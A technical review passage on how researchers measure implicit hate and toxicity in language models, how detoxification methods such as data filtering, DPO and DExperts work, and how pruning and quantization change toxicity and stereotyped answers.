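Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without publishing version numbers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used a newer version to rescore the models in HELM, a large public benchmark, and the models' ranking changed. According to Hartmann and colleagues, when Pozzobon's team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%.

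A compressed model tested in 2023 could therefore score as much less toxic than the original model did in 2020, even if both wrote the same text. To avoid this, researchers need to score both sets of output with the same version of the scorer, which they won't be able to do with Perspective once it has closed. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare new scorers with Perspective on those texts, but the archive has no scores for anything a model writes later.

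Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation did not mention. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* allows continuations of up to 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters in English. If the limit applied there, Perspective scored only about the first quarter of a full-length English continuation.

The available replacements also have problems. Marcuzzi and colleagues score text with Toxic-BERT, part of the open-source Detoxify family of detectors. Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. They warn in the documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service to score outputs for both RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. OpenAI can change the model behind that service without changing the service's name. Because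 these two compression studies used different scorers, their toxicity rates are not directly comparable.

### Comparing the probability of harmful and harmless sentences

A likelihood test does not need a scorer, because the model writes nothing and people have already labelled the sentences. Hosseini and colleagues designed one for implicit hate, using their 6,541 human-rated sentences from ToxiGen. The safety score takes four steps:

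1. Calculate the model's perplexity on each sentence.
2. Divide it by the sentence's toxicity rating, which runs from 1 to 5 (most harmful).
3. Pair every harmful sentence with every benign one. A pair counts 1 if the harmful sentence has the higher result, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise.
4. Average over all pairs.

With n harmful sentences and m benign ones, the formula is:

S = (1 ÷ nm) × Σᵢ Σⱼ F(Xᵢ/tᵢ, Yⱼ/tⱼ)

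X and Y are the perplexities of the harmful and benign sentences, t is the toxicity rating, and F is the count from step 3. The calculation is the same as for AUC, but uses the divided perplexity instead of a detector's score. A score of 1 means every harmful sentence has a higher divided perplexity than every benign one, which Hosseini and colleagues consider ideal.

All 24 models tested, mostly versions of BERT, GPT-2 and similar systems, scored below 0.5 for each of the 13 groups. These scores seem to show that the models assign higher probability to hateful sentences than to harmless ones.

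The undivided perplexities show the opposite. The average log perplexity across the versions of GPT-2 was 3.67 for harmful sentences and 3.45 for benign ones, or perplexities of about 39.3 and 31.5. GPT-2 assigned lower probability to the harmful sentences on average, and the same was true of all 24 models. The table shows how the division changes these two typical values.

| Ratings (harmful, benign) | Harmful sentence | Benign sentence | Higher |
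|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 39.3 | 31.5 | Harmful |
| 4 and 3 | 9.8 | 10.5 | Benign |
| 4.5 and 2 | 8.7 | 15.8 | Benign |
| 4.5 and 1 | 8.7 | 31.5 | Benign |

Harmful sentences in this set have ratings of 4 or 5 and benign ones have ratings of 1 to 3, so the division always shifts the result in the same direction. For this typical pair, even the closest possible ratings, 4 and 3, reverse the conclusion. The third row has the same ratio, 2.25 to 1, as the average ratings that Hosseini and colleagues report.

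A model that gave every sentence the same perplexity would have no preference for hateful text, yet its safety score would be 0, the worst possible. Without the division, GPT-2 would probably score about 0.56, assuming the logarithms of its perplexities roughly follow a bell curve. That score would still be hard to interpret, because the harmful and benign sentences also differ in topic and wording, which affect perplexity.

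For models that write from left to right, Hosseini and colleagues also compared the safety score with other measures of harm towards women. The score had a correlation of 0.14 with a RoBERTa detector trained on ToxiGen and −0.35 with a HateBERT detector. They conclude that detectors miss the implicit hate that their score captures. But the comparison covers at most seven models, and with so few, a correlation weaker than about 0.75 in either direction could plausibly arise by chance. The weak correlations could also come from flaws in the safety score.

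The researchers repeated the test on posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker support than it seems because the corpus has no toxicity ratings, so they assigned 2.25 to every hateful post and 1 to every harmless one. The division also affected both tests in the same way.

### Safety scores of distilled models

The safety score is one of the few measures of implicit hate that researchers have applied to compressed models. Hosseini and colleagues trained 23 small models to imitate GPT-2, which scored 0.289. Nineteen of these students scored higher than GPT-2, and the best scored 0.375. They also tested 24 existing students of BERT-large. BERT-large scored 0.303 and its students scored between 0.283 and 0.322, so distillation made little difference.

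The GPT-2 students were also much worse language models than their teacher. After brief additional training on four ordinary text benchmarks, the teacher's average perplexity was 26.3, while the students' ranged from 39.7 to 172.3. The student with the best safety score averaged 75.5. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between language ability and safety in models like GPT-2.

A student model can get a higher safety score without having learned less prejudice. When a model's perplexities vary widely between sentences, the division has less effect on the ranking, so the model can score closer to 0.5 with no change in its average preference. To check whether this happened, researchers would need to compare each student's perplexities with its teacher's on the same sentences before the division. Until someone does, these results are weak evidence that distillation reduces implicit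 hate.

Marcuzzi and colleagues use pairs of similar sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and measure how often the model assigns lower perplexity, meaning higher likelihood, to the more stereotyped one. A result of 50% means no overall preference. A model that can no longer distinguish the sentences will also score about 50%, so a move towards 50% after compression may reflect damage to the model rather than less bias.

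### Choosing between answers

*BBQ*, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether a model relies on a stereotype when choosing an answer. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote 325 templates about documented stereotypes in the United States and expanded them into 58,492 questions. In one, an Asian man and a Black man arrive at a courthouse for a hearing, and the model is asked, "Who uses drugs?" It can choose either man or an answer such as "unknown".

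Each question has an ambiguous version and a disambiguated one. The ambiguous version gives no evidence about drug use, so "unknown" is the only correct answer. The disambiguated version adds that the Asian man was recently caught with heroin and that the Black man is a drug counsellor. This evidence contradicts the stereotype, so a model that still picks the Black man is answering from the stereotype despite the evidence.

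Parrish and colleagues also ask the opposite question, "Who abstains from drugs?" A model that changes its answer to fit the stereotype has the bias that BBQ is meant to detect. Picking the Black man both times may only mean that the model favours one of the labels. The researchers also swap the groups' roles and the order they appear in. In their tests of older models, accuracy on disambiguated questions was up to 3.4 percentage points higher when the correct answer matched the stereotype.

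Xu and colleagues, who used BBQ to compare compressed models, give these formulas:

ambiguous score = stereotyped ÷ (stereotyped + opposite + unknown)

disambiguated score = stereotyped ÷ (stereotyped + opposite)

Each term is a number of answers. "Opposite" means an answer that contradicts the stereotype. Suppose an original model and its compressed build each answer 100 ambiguous questions:

| | Original model | Compressed build |
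|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers | 20 | 35 |
| Opposite answers | 10 | 30 |
| "Unknown" answers | 70 | 35 |
| Ambiguous score | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Stereotyped share of committed answers | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The ambiguous score rises from 0.20 to 0.35 because the compressed build guesses far more often, not because its guesses are more one-sided. Among the answers that name a person, the stereotyped share falls from two-thirds to just over half.

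Marcuzzi and colleagues use a different formula for ambiguous questions:

bias score = (stereotyped − opposite) ÷ (stereotyped + opposite + unknown)

In the example, this score falls from 0.10 to 0.05, so the same answers show more bias by one published formula and less by the other. Xu and colleagues' formula reflects how often users would see a stereotyped answer, which does become more common. The formula used by Marcuzzi and colleagues reflects which way the model leans overall. Neither score replaces the three counts, because when a paper reports only a score, readers cannot tell which change took place.

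Accuracy helps distinguish these cases. In the example, it drops from 70% to 35%, barely better than picking one of the three answers at random. Random answers would also produce a bias score of about 0 under Marcuzzi and colleagues' formula, so a low score alone does not show that a model is fair. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of small language models, reports F1 alongside the bias scores for this dataset.

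The scale of the disambiguated score can also cause confusion. A model that answered every question correctly would score 0.5 under Xu and colleagues' formula, because half of the correct answers match the stereotype. Yet they report scores of 7.2 and 8.4 for two uncompressed models. These scores make more sense on the scale in *Beyond Bias Scores*, which runs from −100 to 100 with 0 as neutral. If they used that scale, 7.2 would mean that about 54% of the committed answers were stereotyped. It would mean only 7% under the printed formula, read as a percentage.

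BBQ does not test whether a model writes implicit hate. A model could answer every question correctly and still produce a demeaning joke when asked for one.

### Judge models and human labels

Researchers can also have a large language model judge the output, using a prompt that defines implicit hate. Newer judges detect much more than a word list does, but they can also flag too much harmless text. If 2% of a model's output were hateful, a judge with GPT-5-mini's error rates in the Hatebench comparison (8% of hateful texts missed, 18% of harmless ones flagged) would flag about 19.5% of the output, nearly ten times the true share.

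Researchers who know a judge's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In this case, (0.195 − 0.18) ÷ (0.92 − 0.18) gives a true share of about 2%. When hate is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change this estimate a lot. If the rate were 17% instead of 18%, the same 19.5% would imply a true share of about 3.3%. The error rates must also be measured on text similar to the text being tested, and a judge may make different mistakes on a compressed model's output than on the original's.

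The definition of harm in the prompt also affects the result. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can apply a written policy, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition. They recommend that researchers use models with downloadable weights and fixed versions, and publish the settings and system prompt of any model used as a judge.

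They also recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) noted in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that annotators can disagree, so several people should label each text, and researchers should report how often the labels differ.

Annotators can estimate how much of a model's output is harmful without labelling all of it. Suppose a model writes 10,000 continuations and a scorer flags 150 of them. Annotators could check all 150, plus 500 chosen at random from the 9,850 that the scorer passed. If they found implicit hate in 10 of the 500, the scorer probably missed about 197 hateful continuations, more than the 150 it flagged. To measure the effect of compression, researchers would do this for both the original and the compressed model, without telling the annotators which model wrote each text.

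## How models are trained or steered away from hateful output

Developers can reduce hateful output by changing a model's weights through training, correcting its word choices as it generates text, or controlling its inputs and outputs without changing the model. Nearly all experiments on these methods measure toxic generation with automatic scorers such as Perspective or Detoxify, so they show much more about explicit hate than about implicit hate.

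### Filtering the training data

Models learn to write hateful text partly from the hateful text in their training data, so one option is to remove it before training. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained copies of a 1.4-billion-weight model on C4, a large collection of web pages. For some copies, they first removed every page that scored above a chosen limit on Perspective. They also tested a filter on the model's output. The table shows the share of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that led to at least one toxic continuation among 25.

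| Measure | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Pages above 0.2 removed | 28% | 63% |
| Pages above 0.05 removed | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Output filter, and pages above 0.05 removed | 1% | 8% |

The stricter limit removed 78% of the pages. The resulting model predicted ordinary text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Because the filter relied on Perspective, politely worded hate probably stayed in the training data.

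Filtering toxic text out of training data may also make toxicity harder to control later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Without steering, models with more 4chan data wrote more toxic text, but their activations separated toxic from harmless ToxiGen sentences slightly better. The researchers then steered the models by shifting some activations away from the direction associated with toxicity. This made models with a moderate share of 4chan data less toxic than the steered model trained only on C4. Li and colleagues suggest that a model represents a rare concept along with unrelated ones, so suppressing it does more damage.

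### Fine-tuning and preference training

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers more often fine-tune an existing one. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless text makes the model more likely to produce such text, but gives it no examples of what to avoid. Gehman and colleagues found that further training on non-toxic web pages reduced toxicity when the model generated text without a prompt, but prompts could still elicit toxic text. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) found that chat models became more toxic after fine-tuning on non-toxic news comments.

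Preference training uses pairs of continuations, one harmless and one harmful. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) ÷ p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) ÷ p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives a continuation, and p₀ is that probability before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly differences between the ratios p/p₀ affect the loss. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good continuation and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

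DPO reduced toxicity in all the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained with it. The training pairs were in English, but toxicity also fell in other languages, usually more in those with a lot of text on the web. However, Llama 3.1 answered in the wrong language more often after training. In one example, the continuation of a German prompt was no longer toxic but was also no longer in German. The researchers recommend detoxifying a model in each language that people will use.

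*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) examined what direct preference optimization (DPO) changes inside four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO cut the average Detoxify score from 0.50 to 0.24 on prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity. An earlier explanation was that DPO reduces the activation of a few "toxic neurons". To test this, the researchers set those neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activations. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the full reduction, depending on the model.

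The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer. After training, about half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity and the other half more, with a net reduction. The weights barely changed, and each neuron's output weights had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their original values, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers' internal measure of toxicity corresponded mostly to swear words, so these findings may not apply to implicit hate.

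Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, created fine-tuning text that works on several models:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 XL on hate speech to make a toxic copy.
2. Generate text that the original GPT-2 XL finds much more probable than the toxic copy does.
3. Fine-tune any other model on that text.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on ToxiGen prompts about the kinds of groups covered by the hate speech in step 1. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 58% to 29% for Llama 2 7B, and from 78% to 28% for OPT-6.7B. The output also became more repetitive, and Llama 2's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 36%. A gentler setting preserved more variety but reduced Llama 2's share of such prompts only to 55%. These results seem to conflict with the failure of supervised fine-tuning on news comments. The choice of training text may explain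 the difference, since Lu and colleagues selected text for its contrast with a toxic model, while the news comments were merely non-toxic.

### Steering word choice with DExperts

DExperts leaves the main model's weights unchanged and corrects its choice of each token. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, made its toxic and non-toxic helper models by fine-tuning copies of GPT-2. At each step, all three models score the possible next tokens, and DExperts combines the scores:

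P(next token) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The main model's scores are z, the non-toxic model's are z⁺ and the toxic model's are z⁻. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by (P⁺ ÷ P⁻)^α and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. DExperts considers only tokens the main model already rates as likely, so the small models cannot introduce an unrelated word.

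Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose three tokens are possible and α is 2:

| Token | Main model | Non-toxic model | Toxic model | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| his | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.79 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.13 |

The main model would most often choose "her", which could lead to a description of violence. DExperts makes "his" the most likely choice, even though "her" is not an offensive word. The method could therefore also steer a model away from implicit hate if the toxic model had learned which ordinary words lead to it, but Liu and colleagues describe theirs as a model of overt toxicity.

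In a test on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 52% to between 12% and 13%, depending on the size of the two helper models. People who compared individual continuations saw a smaller difference, rating DExperts as less toxic than GPT-2 only about 10% more often than the reverse.

### The 2026 replication

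In their May 2026 replication, Surana and colleagues set α to 1.5. The table adds lengths and delays to the safety results given earlier. A continuation counts as safe if its Perspective score is below 0.5.

| | RealToxicityPrompts, no steering | RealToxicityPrompts, DExperts | ToxiGen, DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored safe | 95.8% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Maximum length | 20 tokens | 20 tokens | 30 tokens |
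| Average time | 0.2 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

Surana and colleagues used a subset of each dataset but do not report how many prompts it contained, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The perfect score probably would not generalise. In the original experiment, 12% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25, so at least 0.5% of all continuations were toxic. At that rate, a sample of a few hundred continuations could easily contain none.

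The delay also varies between studies. DExperts took two to four times as long as GPT-2 alone in the original tests and ten times as long in the replication. Surana and colleagues suggest that ToxiGen prompts took longer because they were harder, but DExperts does the same calculation for every token, however difficult the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the continuations could be 50% longer, which would by itself raise the average from 2.0 to about 3.0 seconds.

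Perspective caught some implicit hate here. The failures that Surana and colleagues describe include stereotypes presented as facts and insults disguised as compliments. Perspective flagged 1.5% of continuations as hateful, but the true share depends on its recall. If every flag was correct and recall was 61%, as on the Implicit Hate Corpus, the true share would be about 2.5%. If recall was only 5%, it would be 30%.

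Some of the flags may also be wrong. Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. In one of their filtered models, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Even so, Perspective did not flag 98.5% of the ToxiGen continuations, so if only 2% of those were hateful, the missed ones would outnumber all the flagged ones. The reported gap of 1.5 points is therefore probably too small.

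Lu and colleagues report the unsteered ToxiGen results that the replication lacks, though for other models. They used a version of DExperts with only a toxic model, trained on hate speech instead of general toxic comments. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 60% to 30% for Falcon-7B, and from 58% to 45% for Llama 2 7B. DExperts therefore reduced toxicity on prompts about minorities, but by very different amounts in the two models. Detoxify scored these outputs, so it probably missed some implicit hate here too.

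### System prompts and output filters

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message to guide the model. Askell and colleagues used a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. It reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, and for toxic prompts the reduction was larger in bigger models. They then trained the model to behave without the prompt as it had with it, a method they call context distillation. This moved the prompt's effect into the model's weights and reduced toxicity by a similar amount.

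Shorter safety prompts mostly failed in tests by Lu and colleagues. They helped OPT-6.7B a little but had almost no effect on Falcon-7B or Llama 2 7B, and the longer one made GPT-2 XL more toxic. The models tested were pretrained models, so the results are a poor guide to modern chat models.

An output filter checks text after the model has written it. Welbl and colleagues had a model write up to four continuations and used a BERT classifier to score each one for toxicity. The filter returned the first continuation that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did. This was more effective than even the strictest filtering of the training data. However, the classifier was trained on online comments labelled for toxicity, and an output filter cannot remove implicit hate that its classifier does not recognise.

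### The cost to minority dialects and topics

Detoxification can make a model worse at harmless text by or about minorities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured GPT-2's perplexity on non-toxic tweets before and after applying several detoxification methods. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it generates text, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned identities such as "gay" or "Muslim".

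They also compared tweets in African American English with equivalents in White-aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. With the strongest setting of GeDi, which steers the main model with a smaller one, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowd workers found that detoxified models wrote worse continuations of prompts in African American English and often changed the subject.

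Xu, Pathak and colleagues blame the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mark it as toxic, and the labels also have the identity-term bias described earlier. A method trained on these labels therefore steers the model away from both the dialect and mentions of minorities. DExperts, which this study did not test, uses the same collection of Jigsaw comments and may have the same problem.

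Perplexity can miss this harm when the mitigation is an output filter. Suppose a filter lets through only a quarter of texts about women but blocks nothing else. By a bound that Welbl and colleagues derive, the loss on a 100-token text about women would rise by at most ln 4 ÷ 100, or about 0.014, per token. Perplexity on that text would therefore rise by at most about 1.4%, which engineers could easily ignore.

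Newer studies still find dialect bias, but they do not show as clearly that detoxification causes it. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version on questions in African American English. The uncensored model's explanations scored 11% higher for readability, while accuracy differed by only 1%. The researchers conclude that safeguards may limit how far a model adapts its style to speakers of the dialect. The comparison covers only responses to African American English, so the uncensored model may write more simply for everyone.

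Preference training could itself introduce bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) finds biases against African American Language in reward models, which score answers during some forms of this training.

Stereotypes can also persist in friendly language that a toxicity scorer would probably not flag. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), models asked to write in the dialect used too few of its grammatical features. They also linked African Americans with stereotypes about their upbringing, in a more positive tone than people use in their own writing.

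### Which measures compression can damage

Pruning and quantization change a model's weights, so they can weaken any safeguard that training has stored there. For example, if preference training moves a weight from 0.300 to 0.306 and quantization rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.02, both values become 0.30 and the change disappears. A move from 0.308 to 0.312 would instead become a move from 0.30 to 0.32, five times as large. Such errors could disrupt the small, widespread changes that Yang and colleagues found, especially because the reduction in toxicity depends on a balance between opposing effects. But errors spread over many neurons may also cancel out. The study did not test compression, so it does not show which happens.

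Pruning could remove weights that a safety measure depends on. Yang and colleagues cite research in which pruning 3% of a model's weights undid its safety training. Those researchers chose the weights deliberately, whereas ordinary pruning methods do not target them.

Filtering training data may withstand compression better than fine-tuning or preference training, since compression is unlikely to restore knowledge that a model never acquired. The other two methods often leave the model able to write toxic text and only make it less likely to do so. Activation steering may work less well after compression because developers calculate the steering direction on the original model, and it may no longer fit the compressed one.

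Compressing the main model does not alter the two small models in DExperts, the wording of a system prompt or a separate output filter. A filter loses accuracy through compression only if developers compress it too, although it may make different mistakes if the main model's output changes. Compression can weaken the effect of a system prompt, because the ability to follow it is stored in the main model's weights. A compressed build that contains only the weights includes none of these measures, so users who download one have to add their own.

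## What pruning does to toxicity and stereotypes

Pruning methods score every weight in a model and remove the lowest-scoring ones. They calculate the scores differently, so two methods can remove very different weights from the same model. The pruned models can also differ in how toxic or stereotyped their output is.

### How a pruning method ranks weights

| Method | Score for a weight W | Needs calibration data | Corrects the remaining weights |
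|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | \|W\| | No | No |
| Wanda | \|W\| × ‖X‖ | Yes | No |
| SparseGPT | W² ÷ [(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ | Yes | Yes |

In Wanda's formula, ‖X‖ is the norm of the weight's input, which measures how large the values reaching that weight are across the calibration texts. Suppose a neuron has two weights, the first 0.5 with an input norm of 0.1 and the second 0.1 with an input norm of 2. Magnitude pruning removes the second because it is smaller. Wanda scores them 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so it removes the first, which contributes less to the neuron's output.

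SparseGPT also takes into account whether other weights can compensate for a removed one. Suppose two inputs nearly always have the same value, and their weights are 0.3 and 0.1. SparseGPT can remove the 0.1 and raise the 0.3 to 0.4, which leaves the neuron's output almost unchanged. In its formula, X holds all of a layer's inputs for the calibration texts, j is the input that the weight multiplies, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The score is low if the weight is small, its input is weak or other inputs carry the same information. If the inputs were uncorrelated and λ were zero, the score would be the square of Wanda's, and the two methods would rank the weights identically.

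None of these scores measures toxicity or bias. Wanda and SparseGPT usually score weights by their effect when the model processes ordinary web text, so a weight that matters mainly for behavior learned in safety training could get a low score.

### Which patterns of zeros save anything

Unstructured pruning can set any individual weight to zero. Semi-structured pruning follows a fixed pattern, usually 2:4, in which two of every four consecutive weights become zero. If the two weights with the smallest magnitudes are zeroed, the group 0.5, −0.1, 0.3, 0.02 becomes 0.5, 0, 0.3, 0. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, which makes the network smaller.

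A weight pruned to zero still takes up 16 bits in an ordinary 16-bit file, and most processors still multiply by it. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, found that unstructured pruning saved neither storage nor running time on Apple hardware. Some graphics processors can skip zeros arranged in a 2:4 pattern. On one of these, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, raised the speed of Qwen-2.5-7B from 27.5 to 73.1 tokens per second.

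The 2:4 pattern is faster but lowers quality, because it has to remove two weights from every group of four even when all four matter. The original Qwen model had a perplexity of 7.1. After SparseGPT removed half of the weights, perplexity was 9.6 without a fixed pattern and 15.9 with the 2:4 pattern. A safety result for a "50% pruned" model may therefore come from a model that saves nothing on ordinary hardware, and a faster model with the same share of zeros may behave worse.

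### The Llama-2 and Tülu-2 experiments

Xu and colleagues compressed the 7B and 13B sizes of Meta's pretrained Llama-2 and of Tülu-2, which other developers made by fine-tuning Llama-2 on 326,000 instructions and responses. They pruned the models with magnitude, Wanda, SparseGPT and GBLM, which combines weights and activations with gradients, a measure of how strongly each weight affects the model's errors. Each method removed 10% to 60% of the weights without a fixed pattern and, in separate runs, half of the weights in 2:4 and 4:8 patterns. They also applied three quantization methods for comparison, which brought the total to 35 compressed versions of each model.

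| Dataset | Task | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Continue 21,744 web sentences | OpenAI's moderation service |
| ToxiGen | Continue 6,016 prompts about 13 groups | OpenAI's moderation service |
| AdvPromptSet | Continue 10,000 prompts based on Jigsaw's comments | OpenAI's moderation service |
| BOLD | Continue 7,201 openings from Wikipedia | VADER, a rule-based measure of positive or negative sentiment |
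| HolisticBiasR | Continue 10,000 openings that mention a group | A classifier of regard, meaning respect for the group |
| BBQ and UnQover | Choose between fixed answers | Formulas based on the answers |

The first five datasets test generated text, and the last two test for stereotyped answers. UnQover contains questions whose answers are not in the context, such as whether a Christian man or a Hindu man "had a reputation of being barbarian". In this experiment, the model had to choose one of the two.

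Xu and colleagues conclude that compression can reduce harm in generated text by making the text worse, while stereotyped answers stay as common or become more common. The clearest example is Llama-2-13B after magnitude pruning removed 60% of its weights. The share of its text showing negative regard fell from between 15% and 41%, depending on the topic, to below 2% for every topic. The researchers warn that the classifier scores the pruned model's output as respectful only because it is no longer language.

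### Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts

The ToxiGen results are the most relevant to implicit hate because the prompts imitate subtle statements about minorities. Llama-2-13B is an exception to the general conclusion on ToxiGen. The table shows its perplexity on Wikipedia text and its average toxicity on ToxiGen after unstructured pruning.

| Method | Perplexity, 50% removed | Toxicity, 50% removed | Perplexity, 60% removed | Toxicity, 60% removed |
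|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 6.8 | 7.2% | 11.8 | 3.3% |
| SparseGPT | 6.0 | 11.7% | 8.3 | 11.0% |
| Wanda | 6.0 | 10.2% | 8.5 | 11.2% |
| GBLM | 6.0 | 8.1% | 8.6 | 8.1% |

The original model had a perplexity of 4.9 and a toxicity of 9.4%. Toxicity fell sharply only with magnitude pruning and rose with SparseGPT and Wanda, the more careful methods.

The rise may be larger than it appears, because the original model's score looks too high. The three quantized builds scored between 7.3% and 7.7%, and magnitude pruning of only 10% gave 7.7%. None of these changes raised perplexity by more than 0.2, and such small changes should not all cut toxicity by about a fifth. The researchers may have tested the original under slightly different conditions. The build that SparseGPT pruned by half was more than one and a half times as toxic as the 8-bit build, which scored 7.4%.

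These percentages are probably average scores, not shares of toxic continuations. Some Tülu-2 builds score 0.02% for a single group, but each group has only about 460 prompts, so a single toxic continuation would make the share 0.2%. A higher average could mean that the model wrote hateful text more often, or that it expressed the same prejudice more crudely, which a scorer detects more easily. Only human labels could show which of these happened.

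Fine-tuning had removed nearly all of the toxicity that the scorer could detect. The original Tülu-2-13B scored 0.14% on ToxiGen, and no pruned build of it reached 1%. The regard classifier gave a different picture, as the share of continuations with negative regard shows:

| Topic | Original Tülu-2-13B | 8-bit build | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 2:4 | Magnitude, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1.4% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 13.7% | 18.7% |
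| Gender | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.3% | 21.2% | 19.7% |
| Disability and ability | 2.5% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 24.2% | 23.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 4.4% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 21.5% | 21.8% |
| *ToxiGen toxicity* | *0.14%* | *0.15%* | *0.08%* | *0.39%* | *0.39%* |

A developer who checked only toxicity would conclude that the fine-tuning still worked after the heaviest pruning. Regard is closer to implicit hate, because text can demean a group without abusing it. But the regard classifier does not detect implicit hate directly, and it may rate text degraded by pruning as more or less negative than it is. After 60% magnitude pruning, it rated Llama-2's text as less negative than before and Tülu-2's as more negative.

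### Stereotypes, groups and dialects

Fine-tuning reduced toxicity but not stereotyped answers. Without compression, Llama-2-13B had a disambiguated BBQ score of 7.2 and the fine-tuned Tülu-2-13B had 8.4. The difference is small, and in the detailed results both models have a rounded score of 0.08. The 7B models differ more, at 0.09 and 0.13. On UnQover, the fine-tuned models were more biased on gender and occupation but about equally biased on nationality.

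Pruning sharply lowered accuracy on disambiguated BBQ questions, and the bias score rose. Ambiguous questions are less useful for measuring the effect of pruning, because the models did poorly on them even before pruning. The unpruned Llama-2-13B chose the correct answer, "unknown", only 17% of the time, about half the rate expected from random guessing.

An overall score can also stay steady while results for individual groups move in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which groups fared worse, and pruning another 10% of the weights could noticeably change a single group's score. Quantizing Llama-2-13B to 8 bits likewise raised its BBQ bias score by 9.4 points for age but lowered it by 1.2 points for combinations of race and gender.

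Quantization generally preserved the models much better than pruning did. At 8 bits, which halves memory, Llama-2-13B's perplexity rose from 4.88 to 4.92. Pruning half of the weights raised it to between 5.95 and 6.82, depending on the method. Overall, quantized models also stayed closer to the original in toxicity and stereotyped answers, while pruned models began to diverge clearly once they had lost 40% of their weights.

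The models' dialect gap existed before compression and remained after it. The original Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 27.4 on tweets in African American English and 19.0 on tweets in White-aligned English. After SparseGPT removed half of the weights, the figures were 33.3 and 22.9. Even the pruned model predicted the White-aligned tweets better than the original predicted the tweets in African American English. The two sets contain different tweets, so some of the gap may come from differences in topic.

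The order of pruning and fine-tuning also matters. Llama-2-7B usually followed instructions better and wrote less toxic text when Xu and colleagues pruned it before fine-tuning rather than after, but it gave more stereotyped answers overall. With 50% pruning by SparseGPT, its UnQover bias score for ethnicity was 0.53 when it was pruned first and 0.37 when it was fine-tuned first.

### Forgotten toxicity or broken text

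*Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?* (Xu and Hu, 2022) sets out two opposing hypotheses. The first is that a large model memorises toxic parts of its training data, and compression makes it forget some of them. The second is that a smaller model ignores less common features and relies on crude shortcuts, which makes it more biased.

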